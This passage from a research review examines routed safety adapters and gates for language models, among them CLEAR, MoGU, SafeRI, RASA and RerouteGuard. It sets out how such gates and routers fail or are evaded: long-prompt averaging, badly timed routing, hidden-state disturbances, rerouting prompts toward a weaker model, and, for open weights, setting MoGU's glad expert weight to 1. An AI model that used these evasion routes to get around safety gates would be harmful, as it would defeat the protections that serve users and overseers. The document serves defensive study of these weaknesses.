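David and Fomin propose a way to improve the ranking that adds little computation. The system appends a short instruction to the user's message asking the model to classify it, and the probe reads the hidden state at the end of that instruction. The system then discards the instruction, so the reply does not change. They tested this on three models with nine datasets that contain attacks, leaving each dataset out of training in turn.

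The instruction raised the average AUC by 3.8 points on Llama 3.1 8B, 3.2 on Gemma 4 12B and 0.6 on Qwen3.5 9B, where the probe was already close to its maximum. The gains were largest where the probe had been weak, such as on HarmBench with Llama, where the AUC rose from 81 to 91. Asking for a label of "A" or "B", with no mention of harm, worked about as well as asking for "malicious" or "benign", so the request to classify seems to matter more than the criterion.

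CLEAR already runs the prompt once to compute its score, so adding the instruction would be easy. However, David and Fomin tested probes as monitors and describe the gain as better ranking rather than better-calibrated scores, so a gate would still need its scores adjusted.

Their results also show that keeping false alarms low means missing more harmful prompts. At a threshold that flags 1% of harmless prompts, they describe their recall on unfamiliar data as similar to that of another team's probes, which caught 43% of the harmful prompts. If a developer uses such a threshold to avoid over-refusal, many unfamiliar attacks will probably get through.

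Long prompts cause a different kind of misrouting. Google DeepMind's probes for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks failed on long prompts when they were trained on short ones (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026, *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*).

Averaging is one cause of missed harmful requests. Suppose a probe gives each harmful token a score of 3 and each ordinary token −1, and that a positive average means harm. A prompt with 20 harmful and 20 ordinary tokens averages 1. A prompt with 20 harmful and 1,980 ordinary tokens averages −0.96, so the probe classifies it as harmless. CLEAR's gate also averages hidden states over the prompt, so it could miss a harmful request inside a long document for the same reason.

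Kramár and colleagues used the highest-scoring token for each of several learned features instead of averaging over tokens, which made the probe more accurate on long prompts. They also trained on more varied data and kept the best of many training runs that differed only in their random starting point. They built a cascade that uses the probe's result when its score is very high or very low and sends borderline cases to a full language model. The cascade made fewer errors than Gemini 2.5 Flash alone at about one fiftieth of the cost. A routed model could also use a cascade, but this would delay borderline requests.

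Replacing the gate with an existing safety classifier is less promising. In *CLEAR*'s comparison, Meta's PromptGuard would have sent nearly all XSTest prompts, including harmless ones, to the adapter, because it detects attempts to override instructions, not harmful requests.

### Decisions made too early or too late

A router's decision can also be correct but badly timed. MoGU routes only the first five tokens, which is safe only if the base model then continues the refusal. Under SafeDecoding, some replies refused first and complied later.

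*CLEAR* cites *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, a 2025 paper by Qi, Panda and colleagues. If safety training mainly changes how a reply begins, a router that acts only on the opening strengthens the part that already had some protection.

CLEAR's gate scores the prompt only once, so it cannot react if the answer later turns harmful. A conversation can also become harmful over several turns, and *CLEAR* covers only single-turn requests. Rescoring at each turn would help if the gate had been trained on whole conversations. Kramár and colleagues trained on multi-turn conversations but say their work does not fully solve the problem.

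SafeRI's gate can react, but one token late. The delay makes little difference when a request is harmful from the start. On SPA-VL's harmful test prompts, SafeRI on Qwen3.5-9B was almost as safe as the always-on adapter.

Failing to detect the point where an answer turns harmful may matter more than the delay. Ma and colleagues cut off each training answer at that point, so the recogniser has no training examples from inside a harmful answer. If it misses the turning point, it may still react to later states that resemble it, but its training does not ensure this. The adapter has the same gap, since it was trained to take over at the turning point and not halfway through a list of instructions.

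Training on later interruption points as well would be a direct remedy. Another remedy, which Ma and colleagues suggest for future work, is to train the recogniser and the adapter together on the gated model's own replies. So far they have trained both on fixed answers.

### Deliberate evasion

An attacker who knows about a gate can try to keep its score low. *CLEAR* includes one test of deliberate manipulation, which it calls exploratory, using Gemma 2 2B and 100 harmful prompts from HarmBench. The test leaves the prompts unchanged and adds small disturbances directly to the model's hidden states, chosen to make the model more likely to comply. The table gives the ASR for disturbances at three depths.

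| Depth of the disturbance | CLEAR | Full fine-tuning | Always-on adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding, before the first layer | 0.0% | 47.0% | 54.0% |
| Middle layer | 7.1% | 35.0% | 48.0% |
| Final layer | 18.4% | 22.0% | 31.0% |

CLEAR did best at every depth, but its lead shrank toward the end of the model. At the final layer it was 3.6 points ahead of full fine-tuning, with a standard error of about 5.7, so that difference is too small to distinguish from noise.

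The larger difficulty is that the CLEAR model had a second defence switched on. From harmless prompts, the researchers estimated the 128 main directions in which hidden states normally vary. At run time, the defence pulls each state *h* back toward that normal region:

h′ = h_normal + γ(h − h_normal)

h_normal is the part of the state that lies within the normal region. The gate sets γ between 0.80, which removes only a fifth of any unusual component, and 0.05, which removes 95%. This pull toward the normal region is designed to cancel the same kind of disturbance that the test adds. *CLEAR* credits the routing for the result, but the pull could explain much of it, and it is unclear from the description whether the other two models had a version of it. Running CLEAR without the pull, or the always-on adapter with it, would separate the two effects.

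The test is also weak evidence about realistic attackers. Users type text and cannot change hidden states directly, and anyone who could change them while the model runs could also set the gate to 0. The disturbances targeted only the reply, not the gate's score. An attacker who kept that score low would weaken both defences at once, because the same score controls the adapter and the pull. The test covers one small model and uses only harmful prompts, so it does not measure over-refusal.

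Attacks that aren't adapted to a defence usually make it look stronger than it is. *When Benchmarks Lie* cites a 2025 study in which attacks tailored to each of twelve recent defences got past them. Kramár and colleagues say that their improvements do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks. Among the routed adapters, only SafeRI seems to have been tested against an attacker that could respond to the defended model's replies. In that test, which used PAIR, the gate made almost no difference.

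### Mixture-of-experts models

Mixture-of-experts models provide better evidence about attacks on routers. These language models split many of their layers into parallel blocks called experts, and a router activates a few of them for each token to save computation. Unlike MoGU's experts, which come from adapters each trained for one behaviour, these experts are parts of the base model that specialise during ordinary training.

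Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models*, found that safety training can make the router in such a model send harmful requests to blocks that already refuse, while leaving the unsafe blocks largely unchanged.

One study fine-tuned OLMoE, a model with 7 billion weights, on refusals, then forced it to use its original routing while it read the prompt. On three types of jailbreak prompts, the model gave harmless replies 99% to 100% of the time with its new routing, but only 54% to 61% of the time with the original routing. Some blocks had become safer, but much of the protection depended on the router.

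Their method, RASA, repairs the blocks themselves in two alternating steps:

1. It finds the blocks that are more active on a successful jailbreak than on the plain version of the same request, and trains only those to refuse, with the routing frozen.
2. It then freezes the blocks and trains the router to treat disguised requests as it treats plain ones.

The loss in the second step is

L_router = average over layers of KL(p_plain ‖ p_disguised)

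where *p* is the average share of the routing that each block receives, and KL is a measure of how far two distributions differ, equal to 0 when they match. After this training, restoring the original routing lowered the share of harmless replies only from 100% to between 94% and 96%. Resetting the repaired blocks to their old values lowered it to 31%, while resetting the same number of random blocks left it at 92%.

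Liang and colleagues tested an attacker with full knowledge of the model, who tried to get a harmful answer while bypassing the repaired blocks. The attack succeeded on 85% of requests to the original model, 60% after full fine-tuning and 12% after RASA. These results come from one attack on one model.

When trained on one type of jailbreak, the RASA repair often gave little protection against the other two, and only training on all three types protected against all three. That version refused more harmless XSTest prompts than the original model, 24% versus 17% on OLMoE and 24% versus 5% on Qwen3. Against an attacker who adapts over a whole conversation, an extended version of RASA raised the share of harmless replies from 20% to only 45–55%.

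As with OLMoE, an attacker can target the routing between adapters if safety depends on it. MoGU's safety depends on routing by design, since its glad expert stays unsafe and only the router keeps it away from harmful requests. The numerical results from OLMoE do not apply to routed adapters, because the routing is too different. OLMoE's router picks 8 of 64 blocks in each of 16 layers, which leaves many ways around a repaired block, whereas MoGU mixes two adapters and CLEAR sets one number. RASA's remedy would also defeat the purpose of MoGU's glad expert by training it to refuse. The remedy suits gated designs better, because the developer can make the base model safer before adding a gate.

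Ordinary fine-tuning can disturb routing without any attack on the router. *SafeMoE* found that after fine-tuning, mixture-of-experts models send harmful requests to different blocks than before, and that attackers can exploit this by training on harmful data. It penalises the gap between the new routing and the original safe model's. On OLMoE, this cut a harmfulness score from 62.0 to 5.0, while task performance fell by less than 1%.

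Preserving the original routing helped much less against jailbreak prompts. In Liang and colleagues' comparison, it raised OLMoE's share of harmless replies only from 47% to 53%, from 10% to 18% and from 24% to 30% on three types of jailbreak prompt. This makes sense because preserving the original routing also preserves its weaknesses. Routed adapters face a similar risk when a developer updates the base model, since the update shifts the hidden states the gate was trained on. A penalty on changes in the gate's scores might help there too.

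Many recent models, including Llama 4 and DeepSeek's, have shared blocks that process every token. *SEAL* (Meng, Hindriks and colleagues, 2026) trains a safety adapter for these blocks alone, so the router cannot skip it. The adapter changes at most 0.25% of the model's weights. It lowered attack success by up to 60% and the average score on five capability tests by at most 1.4%. Combined with a defence of the router, it reduced attack success to 4.8%, less than a fifth of the rate with the router defence alone.

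For adapters, the equivalent would be a small always-on safety adapter beneath a gated one. An attacker who evaded the gate would still face the always-on adapter. But it would also act on every harmless request, so it would have to be weak enough not to bring back the over-refusal the gate was meant to prevent.

### Routers that choose between whole models

Some services save money by using a router to send easy questions to a cheap model and hard ones to an expensive one. *RerouteGuard* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested four such routers, which chose between GPT-4o and the weaker Mixtral 8x7B, on 250 harmful prompts, some plain and some with jailbreaks. Without a router, GPT-4o gave harmful answers to 10.4% of the prompts and Mixtral to 76.0%. The attacks on the routers added text to the prompt to sway the choice of model. The table compares each router with no attack and under the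 most effective one.

| Router | Harmful answers, no attack | Harmful answers, under attack | Prompts sent to Mixtral under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorisation | 42.8% | 73.4% | 96.2% |
| Similarity to past questions | 45.2% | 58.9% | 72.6% |
| Fine-tuned Llama 3 8B | 40.4% | 50.8% | 67.0% |
| BERT classifier | 45.2% | 52.4% | 61.4% |

The measured success rate of 73.4% is close to the weighted average of the two models' rates. With 96.2% of prompts going to Mixtral, that average is 0.962 × 76.0 + 0.038 × 10.4 = 73.5%. The router sent the prompts to a model on which the jailbreaks already worked, so the jailbreaks did not need to become more effective.

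Roughly the same arithmetic applies to a gated adapter, with the base model in Mixtral's place. The vulnerability of these routers is a weaker guide to how easily a gated adapter could be attacked. The routers judge how difficult a question is and were not trained to recognise harm, so a gate like CLEAR's might be harder to mislead. Their jailbreak results also varied widely, which suggests that vulnerability depends heavily on how a router works.

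Zhang and colleagues defend the router with a detector placed in front of it. The detector pairs each new prompt with four known normal ones, checks whether the two prompts in each pair are of the same kind, and blocks the new prompt if most pairs do not match. It cut the success rate of rerouting attacks from between 86% and 100% to zero, but an attacker with full knowledge of the detector still succeeded 26% to 32% of the time. Having all four routers vote gave no protection, because text that misled one router usually misled the others.

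Zhang and colleagues ran these tests on harmless questions that an attacker pushed to the expensive model. They do not report how well the detector stops harmful prompts from reaching the weaker model, which is the case that matters for safety.

The pairwise comparison may also help gates. A version that judged each prompt alone flagged more than 85% of normal exam and mathematics questions as attacks. CLEAR's loss on pairs of prompts improved its gate in a similar way.

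### Open weights

All of these defences work only if the router is running. Anyone who has the model's files can delete the router or set its output to a fixed value. If the router gates a safety adapter, disabling it this way leaves the base model, which is usually already public, so publishing the adapter usually adds no new danger.

The files that Du and colleagues publish for MoGU must include the glad expert for the model to work. Setting the glad expert's weight to 1 and the unwilling expert's to 0 in every layer leaves a model trained to answer harmful requests. MoGU V2 and the design by Hashemzadeh and colleagues carry the same risk.

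How much this adds to the risk is debatable. Fine-tuning can undo an open model's safety training even when the data are harmless, so someone who can fine-tune gains little from a ready-made glad expert. But changing two numbers takes far less skill and computing power than training a model, and the glad expert is already trained on harmful answers.

Repairs survive the loss of a router only if they change the base model's own weights, as RASA does, or parts that run on every token. Meng and colleagues designed SEAL to be resilient, so that the model stays safer even after an attacker fine-tunes it on harmful data or deletes the neurons that matter most for safety. A checksum reveals whether a file has changed, which protects users who download a tampered copy but doesn't stop people from tampering with their own.

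Developers who serve a model only through an interface avoid the problem, because users never receive the files. For those who want to publish a routed model, a gated safety adapter is less risky than MoGU, but it lacks the glad expert, which can push an over-cautious model toward answering.
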